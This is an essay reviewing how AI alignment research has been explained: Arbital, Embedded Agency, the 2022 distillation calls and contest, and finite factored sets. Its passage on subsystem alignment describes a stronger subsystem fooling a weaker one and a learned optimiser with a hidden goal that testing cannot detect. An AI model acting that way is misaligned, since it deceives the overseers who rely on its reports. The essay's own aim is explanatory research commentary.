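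The main reason Andreev gives is that almost nobody wanted to write the intuitive explanations of mathematics that everyone wanted to read. The team had already described in *What's up with Arbital?* how it approached forums and many individuals without finding enough writers. Few people could write as well as Yudkowsky and Soares, and even fewer had time to do it unpaid.

Andreev also blames how the team designed the site. He had wanted to find users early, but Yudkowsky thought they could not give meaningful feedback until they had a finished product to try. The team therefore built features for Yudkowsky, its only serious user, and Andreev used to joke that only one person in the world would be able to use the site. Yudkowsky was nothing like the users they hoped to attract, since hardly anyone except textbook authors writes explanations on his scale.

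*Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, December 2016) proposed that the site instead become the rationalist community's main place for discussion, a role LessWrong had lost. Users would vote on claims by assigning them probabilities. Andreev burned out soon afterwards and came back convinced that people would not put serious work into better debates either. His two colleagues left, and he spent the rest of 2017 on a blogging network for mathematicians before giving up.

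Yudkowsky disputes part of this. He replied that the full design included incentives for writers, which the team ran out of time to build, and that he never expected the versions it did build to attract many users. Two other replies suggest that the missing incentives were important. A contributor to a popular question-and-answer site for mathematics, whom the team had invited to write for Arbital, never did so but found answering questions almost too addictive, because there was no need to choose a topic and thanks and public credit came quickly. An early organiser of the Czech Wikipedia wrote that a dedicated community with its own ranks and rewards, rather than passing visitors, had written most of Wikipedia.

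Both replies are consistent with Olah and Carter's view that explainers need recognition, but they don't show that Yudkowsky's unbuilt features would have provided it. Arbital did show that better tools for explanation are of little use without people who have a reason to explain.

### The move to LessWrong

Arbital deteriorated for several years. Nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all, although volunteers kept a working copy elsewhere. In February 2025 the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to transfer the public pages to LessWrong (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). The import kept lenses as tabs, which LessWrong users can now add to other wiki pages too. One argument for lenses is that someone who dislikes a page can write a rival version without first having to win an edit dispute with the original author.

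Arbital's prerequisites and paths, the part of the site closest to Istre's trails, survive only in a limited, read-only form on the old pages. People writing new LessWrong pages can't use them.

As the team explains in LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, it also chose about twenty of the most valuable and engaging pages and arranged them by hand, using its own taste and the comments of paid test readers. The result is the same reading list for every reader. Of the 19 pages the team recommends most highly, 16 concern advanced AI, two concern Bayes' rule and one is an economics primer. None is mainly about decision theory or logic, so the transfer has done more for AI alignment in general than for agent foundations.

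### How Embedded Agency reorganised the field

*Embedded Agency* appeared in 2018 as a text and as a shorter series of hand-drawn posts, and a lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019. Most of its problems were old, and Demski and Garrabrant call it largely a "refactoring" of MIRI's earlier agenda, a programmer's word for reorganising code without changing what it does. MIRI had previously listed the problems as things that would be useful to understand when aligning AI, while *Embedded Agency* presents them as parts of one mystery about how anything can be an agent inside the world it acts on.

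The four problem areas in "Embedded Agency" come from the differences between Emmy, who lives inside her world, and Alexei, who plays his game from outside. They are decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, though Demski and Garrabrant warn that these are entangled. Logical uncertainty, a separate topic in Soares's guide, becomes part of embedded world-models. Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning become parts of robust delegation. Subsystem alignment has no counterpart in the guide.

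This is close to what Olah and Carter mean by digesting an idea. Soares's guide gave newcomers six topics to learn and little sense of why they belonged together, whereas newcomers to *Embedded Agency* can work out most of the problems by asking what Alexei can do that Emmy can't.

### Decision theory

"Embedded Agency" also discusses the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent's own proof leads it to take the smaller of two banknotes. One proposed repair is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns from experience what each action does. Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing might go well as a rare random act, since the interviewer can't predict it and may forgive a single lapse. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole as a regular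 policy, so the random trials mislead the agent about whether stealing is a good policy.

A card game shows another difficulty. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

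Before the draw, Alice should want to keep every card hidden, but once she sees a low card she is tempted to show it. Under updateless decision theory, she follows the policy that looked best beforehand, so she keeps the card hidden. The theory works only if her earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent much smaller than its world cannot do.

### Embedded world-models

Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis about her world, a difficulty that infra-Bayesianism later addressed. She also has to model a world that contains her model. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with someone mapping the route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate, however careful the mapmaker is.

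Emmy also can't work out everything that follows from her beliefs, though standard probability theory assumes she can. Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a scale, with possible worlds as weights that observations remove. They compare logic to a tree that grows from its axioms and never finishes growing. Until Emmy knows what a hypothesis implies, she doesn't know which side of the scale to put its weight on.

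Improving an agent's model of the world can also cause problems. Soares gives the example of an agent that values diamonds and has a built-in way of recognising carbon atoms. When it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles, its new model contains objects with six protons but nothing labelled carbon, so it may start searching for "true carbon" that does not exist.

### Robust delegation

An agent that builds a more capable successor has to give it a goal, and the written goal will only approximate what the agent wants. By Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen. In the mildest, a coach who picks basketball players by height finds that they play less well on average than expected from their height, because height is an imperfect guide to skill. A measure can also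 fail at extreme values, or because it doesn't cause the goal, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. In the worst case, another agent deliberately manipulates the measure.

One partial defence is to optimise less hard. Suppose an agent trusts some distribution of plans, and its estimates of their value are wrong by *c* on average. If it picks at random from the fraction *f* of plans that look best, it overestimates the value of its choice by at most *c*/*f* on average. If *c* is 1, the bound is 10 when the agent chooses from the best tenth and 100 when it chooses from the best hundredth. Choosing from a smaller fraction may find better plans but allows larger errors. Demski and Garrabrant point out that nobody knows where the trusted distribution should come from, and that such an agent has no particular reason to build successors that are equally restrained.

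### Subsystem alignment and the drawings

An agent can face conflict among its own parts as well as with the outside world. Demski illustrates this with a deliberately crude agent design with two subsystems. One is meant only to form accurate beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may be easier for the second to fool the first than to do well.

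Demski and Garrabrant present the design as a drawing with little accompanying text. They say that the stronger subsystem may decide to fool the other, "as depicted", and rely on the drawing to show it. The drawing turns an abstract worry about the components of a program into an obvious conflict of interest between two characters.

The drawing also makes the conclusion a little too easy to accept, because it shows the subsystems as agents with their own goals, and whether they are such agents is the point in dispute. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is not particularly realistic and give the missing argument afterwards in the text. A program that searches a large enough space of possible solutions may select one that is itself an optimiser with a different goal. For example, evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things.

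Testing may not reveal the difference. Suppose we want a program that only ever prints 1, and we can watch what it prints but can't understand its code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such wait grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so no practical period of testing can rule out a 0.

### Who has used it

Several readers said that *Embedded Agency* was the first thing that made MIRI's research comprehensible to them. One lacked the mathematics to get a feel for the formal papers and found the informal account extremely helpful. Another restated the idea correctly when someone asked whether embedded agency was the same as embodied cognition, a view in the philosophy of mind. The reply was that embodied cognition concerns the way an agent has a body, while embedded agency concerns the mere fact that the agent is part of the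 world.

The drawings of robots may have contributed to the confusion. In another reply to the same question, a member of the project explained that an embedded agent does not need a robot body. Software without a body still runs on physical hardware, which is enough to raise all the problems. Another reader missed the point and suggested reversing the idea to "embedded environment", with the world inside the agent.

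In August 2020, Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated all the versions of *Embedded Agency*. In Bensinger and Demski's *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency*, Demski said that in many places the old text had "gestured at an idea" without going far enough to explain it.

The series also appears on reading lists outside MIRI. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published a narrated version of the opening part for its AI Safety Fundamentals course. Researchers, including Gillen's team, also use the series, and Garrabrant believed that Wentworth considered it especially close to his own research programme. One reader of Wentworth's plan said it built on what they had learned from *Embedded Agency*.

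Evidence that the series recruited anyone is much weaker. One reviewer wrote that it was the first thing they had read about AI alignment that raised the right questions. A recruit might say this, but the reviewer did not mention taking up research because of the series. Nobody seems to have surveyed agent-foundations researchers about what drew them to the field. Citation counts would be a poor substitute, because much of the field's work consists of forum posts that the usual indexes don't cover.

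### Money, upkeep and what the explanations were about

Soares, Demski and Garrabrant wrote as members of MIRI, so MIRI presumably paid for the guide and *Embedded Agency* out of its research budget. Arbital was a for-profit company that raised $300,000 from about nine investors in August 2016, mostly on the strength of Yudkowsky's reputation. The company was mainly building software, and volunteers wrote for the site without pay. Writers were scarce, so some of the money would probably have been better spent on them.

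None of the three had a dedicated maintainer for long. Soares's guide needed updating whenever MIRI published something important, but it was rarely updated. Arbital needed working servers as well as new pages, and after 2017 it depended on other people to rescue it. *Embedded Agency* had one thorough revision by one of its authors. It has needed less upkeep because its descriptions of open problems, such as how to combine logic with probability, stay accurate until someone solves them.

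The subject matter explains much of this difference. The guide directed readers to technical results but relied on the papers for most of the explanation. Arbital's best-known guides explained mathematics that was already well understood. *Embedded Agency* describes some of the field's results, including logical induction and updateless decision theory, but usually in a few paragraphs that lead to the next difficulty. It shows readers why a new theory is needed but leaves them far from able to use one. Demski, who drew the pictures, was in the same position when he tried to learn infra-Bayesianism.

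## The 2022 call for distillers and what followed

MIRI's researchers mostly explained their own work. In his April 2022 post *Call For Distillers*, John Wentworth asked for people who would explain the work of others (Wentworth, 2022). A student contest and a six-week course followed within five months, along with much argument about whether distillation is a job.

By 2019, LessWrong users were already citing *Gathering thoughts on Distillation*, which suggested an official distillation pipeline for the site. It noted that people had always been free to post questions on LessWrong, but posted more of them once the site had a feature for it.

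### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth began with his own result that two definitions of an abstraction are equivalent. One defines it as information that a system holds redundantly, and the other as information that stays relevant at a distance. He published the result about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it decently took so much work. He still didn't think the explanation was very good, and he hadn't yet written one that showed why the result was interesting.

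Olah and Carter had counted the hours that readers lose to bad explanations. Wentworth's example adds the delay before there is anything to read.

Wentworth described two roles. The first, an independent distiller, works alone from published research, explains what a result is for, invents new examples and finds the intuitive story behind the argument. He cited Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, as a model for this role, though Miles aims at a somewhat more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind.

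An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see work in progress. Wentworth thought it could also speed up the research itself, since a good example helps the researcher as well as the reader. His model for the role was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed Xu did this as a step towards technical research of his own. Wentworth expected many people to do the same, but thought those who specialised in distillation for the long term would become better at it.

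He thought the scarce skills were thinking of examples while reading or discussing mathematics and extracting the intuitive story from a proof. A distiller must also do most of the work of understanding the researcher and explaining the ideas to the reader, so that neither has to spend much effort. Olah and Carter call this work interpretive labour. An adjunct also needs to write quickly and without too much perfectionism.

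Wentworth advised beginners to choose some research and explain it. The results are public, so a beginner soon has samples to show a funder, although the early ones may not be very good. He suggested two funders, the Long Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. The second closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Becoming an adjunct is harder because it requires a willing researcher. Wentworth recommended asking one, which he thought people do too rarely, or first distilling some of the researcher's public work.

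One reader was puzzled that anyone needed a distiller, and couldn't understand how people do mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind. The reader had also given up on infra-Bayesianism, and complained that proofs written out in prose are mostly obvious steps, with nothing to mark the few that make the proof work. If this is right, researchers often have what their readers need but leave it out. Wentworth's two months suggest that including it takes a long time, even for someone who wants to.

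### What one distillation cost

Someone asked Wentworth which of his posts most needed distilling. He gave a list in order of priority, but declined to offer bounties for them because he didn't want the overhead. He added that the target audience for distillations was everyone except him, so other people were well placed to set up bounties.

Later that month, as an experiment, he posted *[Request for Distillation] Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* (Wentworth, 2022), a short proof with no examples, motivation or context, and hoped that somebody else would write a readable version. A reader called Jacob offered $500 for one.

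The proof concerns an agent that does not know which of several possible worlds it is in. It never makes a choice when another would do at least as well in every world and better in some. By a well-known result in economics, such an agent acts as if it gave each world a weight and maximised the weighted sum of its results. The weights can be made to add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. Wentworth then shows that if the agent makes each decision with only limited information, it must act as if it had updated those probabilities on that information.

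An example with invented numbers shows why. An agent will read some reviews and then choose between a Korean restaurant and a sushi bar. It considers three worlds, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reviews favour the Korean restaurant in the first two worlds and the sushi bar in the third. The Korean meal would be worth 8 in the first world and 2 in the second, while sushi would be worth 5 in both.

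Suppose the reviews favour the Korean restaurant. Eating there adds 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.6 to the weighted total, and eating sushi adds 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.0. The third world doesn't affect the comparison because the agent would have seen different reviews there. Dividing both figures by 0.8, the combined weight of the two remaining worlds, doesn't change which is larger, and it gives 5.75 and 5, the expected values of the two meals given the reviews. So the agent picks the meal with the higher conditional expectation, although nobody built it to use conditional probability.

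Thomas Kwa took on the task in *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions* (Kwa, 2022). He opens with a poker player who has never studied probability but knows what to do if an opponent raises, then works through the algebra using the example of someone choosing where to eat in Berkeley. These examples make the derivation far more inviting than the bare proof.

He spent about three days on it, only two or three hours of them on understanding the mathematics. He sent Wentworth several drafts, and their conversations took about two hours of Wentworth's time. Wentworth had estimated that he could have written the explanation himself in one full day, or in three to four hours if a conversation had already made him think about how to put it.

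Assuming eight-hour days, Kwa spent 24 hours to save Wentworth a net 6. On time alone, this was worthwhile only if an hour of Wentworth's is as valuable as at least four of Kwa's. That is possible, and the calculation leaves out anything Kwa learned, but it is a poor result for a task that looked ideal for a distiller, since the proof was short and its author was willing to help.

Kwa was not satisfied either. The point seemed fairly obvious to him, and he thought he had used far too many words to explain it. He concluded that distillers should explain the work of researchers who write less well than Wentworth. He suggested Christiano's blog posts, which he called "somewhat famously opaque", and ideas that researchers are too busy to write down.

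The attempt helped improve the original. Another reader who planned to try the task noticed that some probabilities were missing from the sums, and Wentworth corrected the error. Kwa asked why the argument needed several decisions when it seemed to work for one. Wentworth admitted that his first answer wasn't very good. In his second, he explained that one can always describe a single decision as if the agent cared only about what it observes, so the explanation doesn't need worlds. He expected this to stop being true with enough decisions based on different information, but he had not yet found an example to prove it.

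Kwa's piece describes an agent that chooses the highest-rated restaurants when it reads one review site and the lowest-rated when it reads another. If the agent makes enough inconsistent choices like this, there may be nothing about the restaurants themselves that it is maximising. The claim that an agent maximises expected value over worlds therefore rules out some behaviour. In showing this, the piece has modest success on the fourth test for a distillation, that it should expose weaknesses in the original.

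Jacob was too busy to judge the result. He spent two hours reading Wentworth's post and Kwa's, but did not get far enough to decide whether Kwa had captured the argument. He said he would still pay if someone he trusted vouched for Kwa's post. Wentworth had said that judging was the main reason he offered no bounty himself. He suggested that Jacob read the distillation and see whether the long title of the original now made sense, though a reader could pass that test and still misunderstand the argument.

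### The student contest

An effective altruism student group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced the AI Safety Distillation Contest in April 2022, citing the need for more distillers. Under the rules in *Calling for Student Submissions* (EA UC Berkeley, 2022), anyone enrolled at a university could enter. Entrants had to choose a piece of alignment research, explain it more clearly and add a new example or application. The prizes were $2,500 for first place, $1,250 for second, up to five awards of $500 and up to ten of $250.

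Recruitment was the first aim on the organiser's list. Useful distillations came last, with the word "potentially" attached.

The contest attracted 48 entries from 26 universities, after 165 people had registered interest. Two judges scored each entry, from a panel of five who all worked on alignment. To allow for strict and lenient judges, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 counted as 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The group awarded 17 prizes worth $9,000 in total.

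The winning entry, by Berkeley student Adam Khoja, was on agent foundations. It explained Wentworth's selection theorems, a research programme on the kinds of agent that evolution, training or markets tend to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with an explanation of universal adversarial perturbations, small changes that can make an image-recognition system misclassify most images. The organiser's announcement of the results gives the subjects of only these two entries. Probably few of the others were on agent foundations, because the suggested readings were mostly about AI alignment in general, though they included a few of Wentworth's posts. A commenter had proposed adding Demski's work on decision theory and Kosoy's on infra-Bayesianism to the readings.

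Another commenter worried that students could easily write distillations that seemed good but contained subtle misunderstandings only a specialist would notice. Having alignment researchers as judges was a sensible precaution, but they scored qualities such as clarity and depth of understanding, and nobody checked what readers had learned. The best evidence of what readers learned is that the organiser, who had not studied computer science, and a couple of other people found the entries helpful.

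The contest was more successful at recruiting people. Most of the five Berkeley entries came from students who had no previous contact with the group, and one of those students won $500. A couple of the newcomers later joined its reading groups or social events. After consulting Wentworth, the organiser reported that the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors.

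The contest took the organiser 60 to 80 hours and other people about 70, or roughly three hours per entry. The organiser thought the time was worth it if the contest led a few more people into AI safety. That may be so, but the report on the contest appeared about two months after it closed, far too early to know whether anyone had gone on to do research.

### A practicum, a training programme and wider calls

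*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* came out in August 2022 and invited people to a six-week trial course starting the following month. The course's organisers wanted three to five groups, each with three or four participants and a facilitator. One of the organisers, Callum McDougall, had just won a $500 prize in the student contest.

Participants were to spend the first week on why distillations are valuable and the second on how to structure one, using well-written technical papers as models. In the third week they would learn how to understand difficult material. They would write during the fourth and fifth weeks, and in the last week review how well their methods had worked. The organisers compared this to the scientific method, since each participant would form a hypothesis about what makes a distillation useful and then test it. They admitted they were not sure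 of the answer themselves.

One applicant thought the beginning was too theoretical and wanted to write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it. Kwa's experience supports this view, since Kwa understood the proof within a few hours and spent the rest of the three days trying to explain it. The organisers do not seem to have published an account of how the trial went, so we can't tell whether their approach produced better explanations.

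SERI MATS also included distillation in its training. In July 2022, for instance, a participant posted a distillation of Hubinger's "training stories", a way to explain why a particular training method should produce a safe AI system. Writing up a mentor's ideas is a reasonable exercise because the mentor can correct mistakes. But the programme was training researchers, who were likely to stop distilling once they had their own ideas, as Wentworth thought Xu had intended to do.

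Other schemes moved further from his proposal. In August, the Center for AI Safety announced *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, which accepted videos, podcasts and infographics as well as writing. The same month, Julian Hazell extended the idea to the whole effective-altruism movement in *Another call for EA distillers* (2022). He wanted one person or a small team to summarise all the movement's important ideas. These efforts may well have been useful, but explaining ideas to a general audience doesn't require the skills Wentworth had called scarce, and none of this work would have helped a specialist follow a difficult proof.

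The supporters of distillation had little data to offer. *The benefits of distillation in research* includes a graph in which distillation speeds up research, but its author has only "shallow confidence" in the curve.

### Is distillation separate from research?

Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, doubted that it is. Researchers also read things, get confused and later become less confused, but they may not take the time to write up how that happened. And someone who sets out to explain a paper may discover that it is wrong, which is an original result.

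Byrnes would have extended the call to more people. He wanted funders to reward good explanations even when the content wasn't new, and newcomers to write whatever would have cleared up their own recent confusion. He thought active researchers should consider pausing to explain their work, even if this slowed them down. He had spent much of the previous five months doing so, and suspected he had learned more from writing his explanations than any reader would learn from them.

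Another commenter thought the whole idea came from treating alignment as mathematics, where the unit of work is a theorem that may be badly written but is hard to dispute. Much conceptual work on alignment is closer to a long argument across blogs, papers and talks, with rejoinders and retractions, and it is hard to say which contributions to such an argument are distillation. Agent foundations contains both kinds of work. Kwa could assume Wentworth's proof was correct and concentrate on explaining it, but nobody can explain why a definition of agency is right without joining the dispute over whether it is.

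In the main reply to Byrnes, a commenter argued on practical grounds that many people who want to be alignment researchers would not be good enough to do very effective research, but that some could be effective distillers or teachers. Olah and Carter had warned against just this view. Someone replying to Hazell's call argued the opposite, that distilling well takes nearly the same skills as research, so most people who could do it become researchers for status or impact. On this view, newcomers can still write good but not great explanations.

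Kwa's experience fits the pessimistic view better. He understood the mathematics quickly but was still unhappy with his explanation after working on it for three days. Someone who struggled with the proof would presumably have done worse.

A mathematician raised a different objection, arguing that researchers should have to explain their own work. The mathematician had worked in arithmetic geometry, where authors must explain their arguments fully, and in enumerative geometry, where poor and incomplete explanations are standard. Leaving out explanations sometimes lets enumerative geometers move faster, but it also leaves gaps in the foundations that cause a lot of trouble later, and occasionally a critical point lies in a detail that nobody wrote down. The mathematician admitted that many colleagues would not see this as a bad thing and that the complaint was strictly about rigour, but had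 found that rigour and explanation usually go together.

Wentworth had not asked researchers to stop explaining their work, but he came close to doing so himself in his experiment with the bare proof. The missing example came up only because Kwa asked about it. Wentworth would probably have noticed the gap if he had written the full version himself. A researcher who leaves the explaining to a distiller loses that check unless the distiller asks good questions and the researcher has time to answer them. This favours adjunct distillers over independent ones, but it also makes an adjunct hard to distinguish from a junior collaborator.

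### The dispute over the word

Distillation in chemistry removes most of a mixture and leaves something concentrated, and several people complained that readers of alignment research need the opposite. One commenter compared a dense proof containing almost no English with an explanation of the same proof that uses examples, diagrams and stories and makes each point several times. The explanation is what helps readers, even though the proof is more concentrated.

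A researcher who was looking for distillers and was happy to pay them suggested that the work is often "dilution & blending". He could put the core of an idea in a few sentences, but the steps between sentences were too large for most readers or relied on things they didn't know.

A few people defended the word. One pictured a distiller taking a physics paper with pages of formulae and removing the jargon and specialised knowledge to leave the main ideas. This describes a summary well enough, but not what Kwa did, which was to expand a short proof to several times its length.

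Nobody found a better name than "distillation". "Pedagogy" was one candidate, but a commenter objected that it also covers things like how long a lecture should last before a break. LessWrong's page on *distillation and pedagogy* keeps both words and defines pedagogy broadly, as the method and practice of teaching. "Review" already has several other meanings, and "explainer" seemed to cause the least trouble. Another critic found the term "distillation" off-putting and asked what was so special about alignment that "writing", "teaching" and "explaining" would not do.

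The choice of word may have affected what people wrote. For example, the student contest gave marks for concision, which suits a summary of a rambling series of posts but could penalise someone who adds the missing steps to a proof.

### Credit, skill and money

One commenter warned that writing distillations could damage an academic career. He had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, with more examples and full credit to its author. When he described the project on a forum for academics, many respondents called it plagiarism or theft, and some said he was unfit to be a graduate student. He had written that he would "publish" the piece, which readers took to mean in a journal, but they stayed hostile after he explained that he meant on his blog.

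Another commenter doubted that this would happen often and thought a sentence at the top with a link to the original would satisfy almost any academic. That seems right for alignment forums, where people were asking others to distil their work. Still, the story fits Olah and Carter's complaint that researchers do not regard explanation as a contribution, and it gives people who hope to return to a university a reason to be careful.

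In May 2022 a critic made the more general argument that encouragement and money would mostly produce mediocre explanations. The critic thought that explaining depends heavily on taste, that it is hard to learn alone, and that basically nobody can do it reliably. Mentors would help, but there are few of them and their knowledge tends to stay within a small circle. The critic wanted people to study explanation as a science and develop reusable techniques.

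Wentworth broadly agreed. He said his post had been worth writing because it took little effort, but it had not dealt with the main obstacle to good distillations. He thought money could work if funders can identify the few great explainers, which he expected to be unusually easy because anyone can read an explanation and see whether it helps. The main danger is that readers may think they understand when they don't, and he thought they could largely avoid this by trying to use what they had learned.

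Jacob's bounty is a counterexample, though only one. He was willing to pay and spent two hours reading, but he still couldn't tell whether the explanation had worked. Another commenter suggested paying by votes, with larger sums for Alignment Forum posts that reach 10, 25 or 50 points. The sponsor would then not have to judge the explanations, but the money would reward popularity, and people often upvote things they haven't fully understood.

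Someone proposed an easier check, in which the distiller sits beside a reader from the intended audience, asks the reader to think aloud, and watches where the explanation fails. Software designers routinely test their products this way. Neither the contest's scoring nor the practicum's published plan included this check.

By this time, one alignment researcher who also studies the history of scientific progress had written that most of the distillations he had seen on the forum, including a fair number of his own, were useful exercises for their writers but "completely useless for most other people". Byrnes had said something similar about his own writing and counted the exercise as a benefit. Students benefit from it too, but if nobody else does, they could keep the work private so that others don't spend time reading it.

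### A later review

Looking back at Wentworth's post, a LessWrong reviewer described a wave of distillation projects but wasn't sure how much of it the post had caused, since people seemed ready for it. The reviewer thought some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and now flinched at the word "distillation" in a title.

The reviewer explained that good distillation takes a lot of skill and that most of the people doing it were still learning. The reviewer thought it had been reasonable to encourage them, and had sometimes done so, but together their posts had made good distillations harder to find. Olah and Carter would call this noise, so an effort to reduce research debt had slightly increased it. This is one reader's impression, not based on a count of good and bad posts, but it agrees with what Kwa and the alignment researcher had said about their own attempts.

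The reviewer did not blame Wentworth, who had listed the skills required and recommended investing in them. Wentworth had called for distillers, but the response was mostly individual distillations. A contest that pays a student once, or a training programme that sets a distillation as an exercise, does not automatically produce a long-term distiller.

That would require a salary. A commenter from the research organisation Rethink Priorities said it was hiring researchers who would do some distillation. The closest match to Wentworth's adjunct role was the infra-Bayesian job Demski had advertised a few weeks before the call.

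## Explaining finite factored sets and natural abstractions

Most of the 2022 distillations explained research without changing it, but in two cases the explainers also added to it. Magdalena Wache introduced finite factored sets in pictures and later wrote most of a research paper that develops the theory. Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan set out to explain John Wentworth's natural abstractions programme and supplied proofs that he had only sketched.

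### Time order from probabilities

A correlation between two things doesn't show which came first. Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs addresses this by using patterns of correlation among several variables, but somebody has to choose those variables beforehand and may choose the wrong ones. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) wanted to start with only the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and to consider every variable that could be defined on them. Many of those variables determine one another, which Pearl's usual tools can't handle, so Garrabrant replaced the graphs with a different structure, the finite factored set.

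The four two-bit strings are enough to show how it works. Besides the two bits, we can define a variable called XOR, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

| String | First bit | Second bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A group of variables is a factorisation of the set of two-bit strings if every combination of their values matches exactly one string. Any two of the first bit, the second bit and their XOR form a factorisation. For example, a first bit of 1 and an XOR of 1 match only the string 10. All three together do not form one, because no string has two 0s and an XOR of 1. The only other factorisation is a single variable that takes a different value for each of the four strings.

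A set of six elements has 61 factorisations and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't include these numbers, and added them.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Suppose the factors are two bits. The history of the first bit is then just the first bit, while the history of their XOR is both bits, because neither bit alone determines the XOR. Garrabrant defines one variable as coming before another if its history is only part of the other's. Each bit therefore comes before the XOR, but neither bit comes before the other.

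This fits the everyday idea of time, because if we learn the factors one by one, we can never work out the XOR before we know the first bit.

The order depends on the factorisation, however. If the factors are the first bit and the XOR, then the second bit comes after both. We can't choose between the factorisations from the strings alone, so we need their probabilities. Garrabrant's main theorem is that if the histories of two variables share no factor, the variables are independent whatever probabilities we give the factors, provided the factors themselves are independent. If the histories do share a factor, some choice of probabilities makes the variables dependent. An independence in the data is therefore a clue to how the outcomes factorise.

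### The pictures

Garrabrant had already explained the theory in a talk and, in June 2021, on the podcast AXRP (2021), but his written introduction was long and mathematically dense. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022) took a different approach, and LessWrong lists it as a 14-minute read. It came out of a distillation workshop that Wentworth led at SERI MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers.

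Wache drew the elements of a set as shapes with different colours, forms and fillings. In one exercise, red rings divide eight shapes into two groups, and the reader has to identify the properties of a shape that would reveal its group, which are the history. In another, a single ring contains every shape, so the history is empty. Garrabrant's paper defines the same ideas with partitions, bijections and Cartesian products.

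She left out the proofs and the definition of conditional orthogonality, which Garrabrant needs for the full version of his theorem. She also reduced the theorem to the rule that variables with separate histories are independent, and put a more exact statement in a footnote.

Her main example is an experiment that produces two bits. The result is 00 in 1 per cent of runs, 01 in 9 per cent, 10 in 81 per cent and 11 in 9 per cent. The bits are dependent, since the first is 0 in 10 per cent of all runs but in only about 1 per cent of runs where the second is 0. From these frequencies alone, someone using causal graphs couldn't tell which bit influences the other.

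We can infer the order of the two bits from their XOR, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. The bits match in 10 per cent of runs, whether the first bit is 0 or 1, so the first bit and the XOR are independent. If this independence is not a coincidence, they have separate histories. The second bit depends on both, so the first bit comes before the second.

One reader didn't believe this and wrote a short program that chose the second bit first, used it to choose the first bit, and still produced Wache's percentages. Wache agreed that the program worked, but said it needed exactly the right settings. If we make the program's second bit a fair coin and keep its other settings the same, the bits match in about 2 per cent of runs where the first bit is 0 and about 34 per cent of runs where it is 1, so the first bit and the XOR are no longer independent. If the experiment instead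 chooses the first bit and the XOR separately, they stay independent at any settings.

The reader then correctly restated the answer as an assumption that independences in the data come from the causal structure and aren't finely tuned coincidences. This is good evidence that the distillation passes the first of the four tests, which is whether readers grasp the idea.

Someone else objected that theorems ruling out such coincidences depend on conditions that Wache agreed her example did not meet. Nor had anyone shown that the assumption was reasonable for a variable like the XOR, which she had constructed for the purpose. The critic was still uneasy when they returned later. Another commenter found a mistake in how Wache had checked her conclusion with Pearl's graphs, and she replaced the argument. She had assumed that we can always work out a hidden common cause from the two bits, but smoke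 from a kitchen window and screams from the house might both come from a fire without proving that there is one.

The mistake was in Wache's own addition, not in Garrabrant's theory. But Garrabrant's paper had emphasized the comparison with Pearl, and readers of the pictures could now discuss in detail where the two approaches disagree.

A LessWrong moderator who promoted the post praised the exercises and pictures, and began to think of a factorisation as a box with one dimension per factor. But the moderator found the pictures less helpful towards the end and came away with a weaker grasp of the causal inference. Another reader asked how to find the right factorisation. Wache thought there was probably a formal procedure but didn't know whether anyone had written it up. Readers could therefore learn the concepts from the post without being able to apply them to new data.

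On LessWrong's page on *Finite Factored Sets*, her post has a score of 183 and 35 comments, while Garrabrant's original has a score of 151 and 97 comments. The scores suggest that more people liked the pictures than the original, though votes are weak evidence of understanding.

### From the pictures to a paper

Two years later, Wache co-wrote *Factored space models* (2024) with Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Matthias Mayer, Leon Lang and Holger Dell. The paper rebuilds finite factored sets in the ordinary language of probability, with random variables in place of partitions.

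The explanation begins with a situation that no causal graph can represent fully. An example is a set of readings, their average, and a noisy report of the average. The readings give no further information about the report once we know the average, and neither does the average once we know the readings. The rules for reading independence off a graph then imply that the readings and the average together give no information about the report, which is false. This happens because the average is an exact function of the readings. The temperature of a gas is likewise a function of the energies of its particles, so the problem arises whenever someone describes a system both in detail and in summary.

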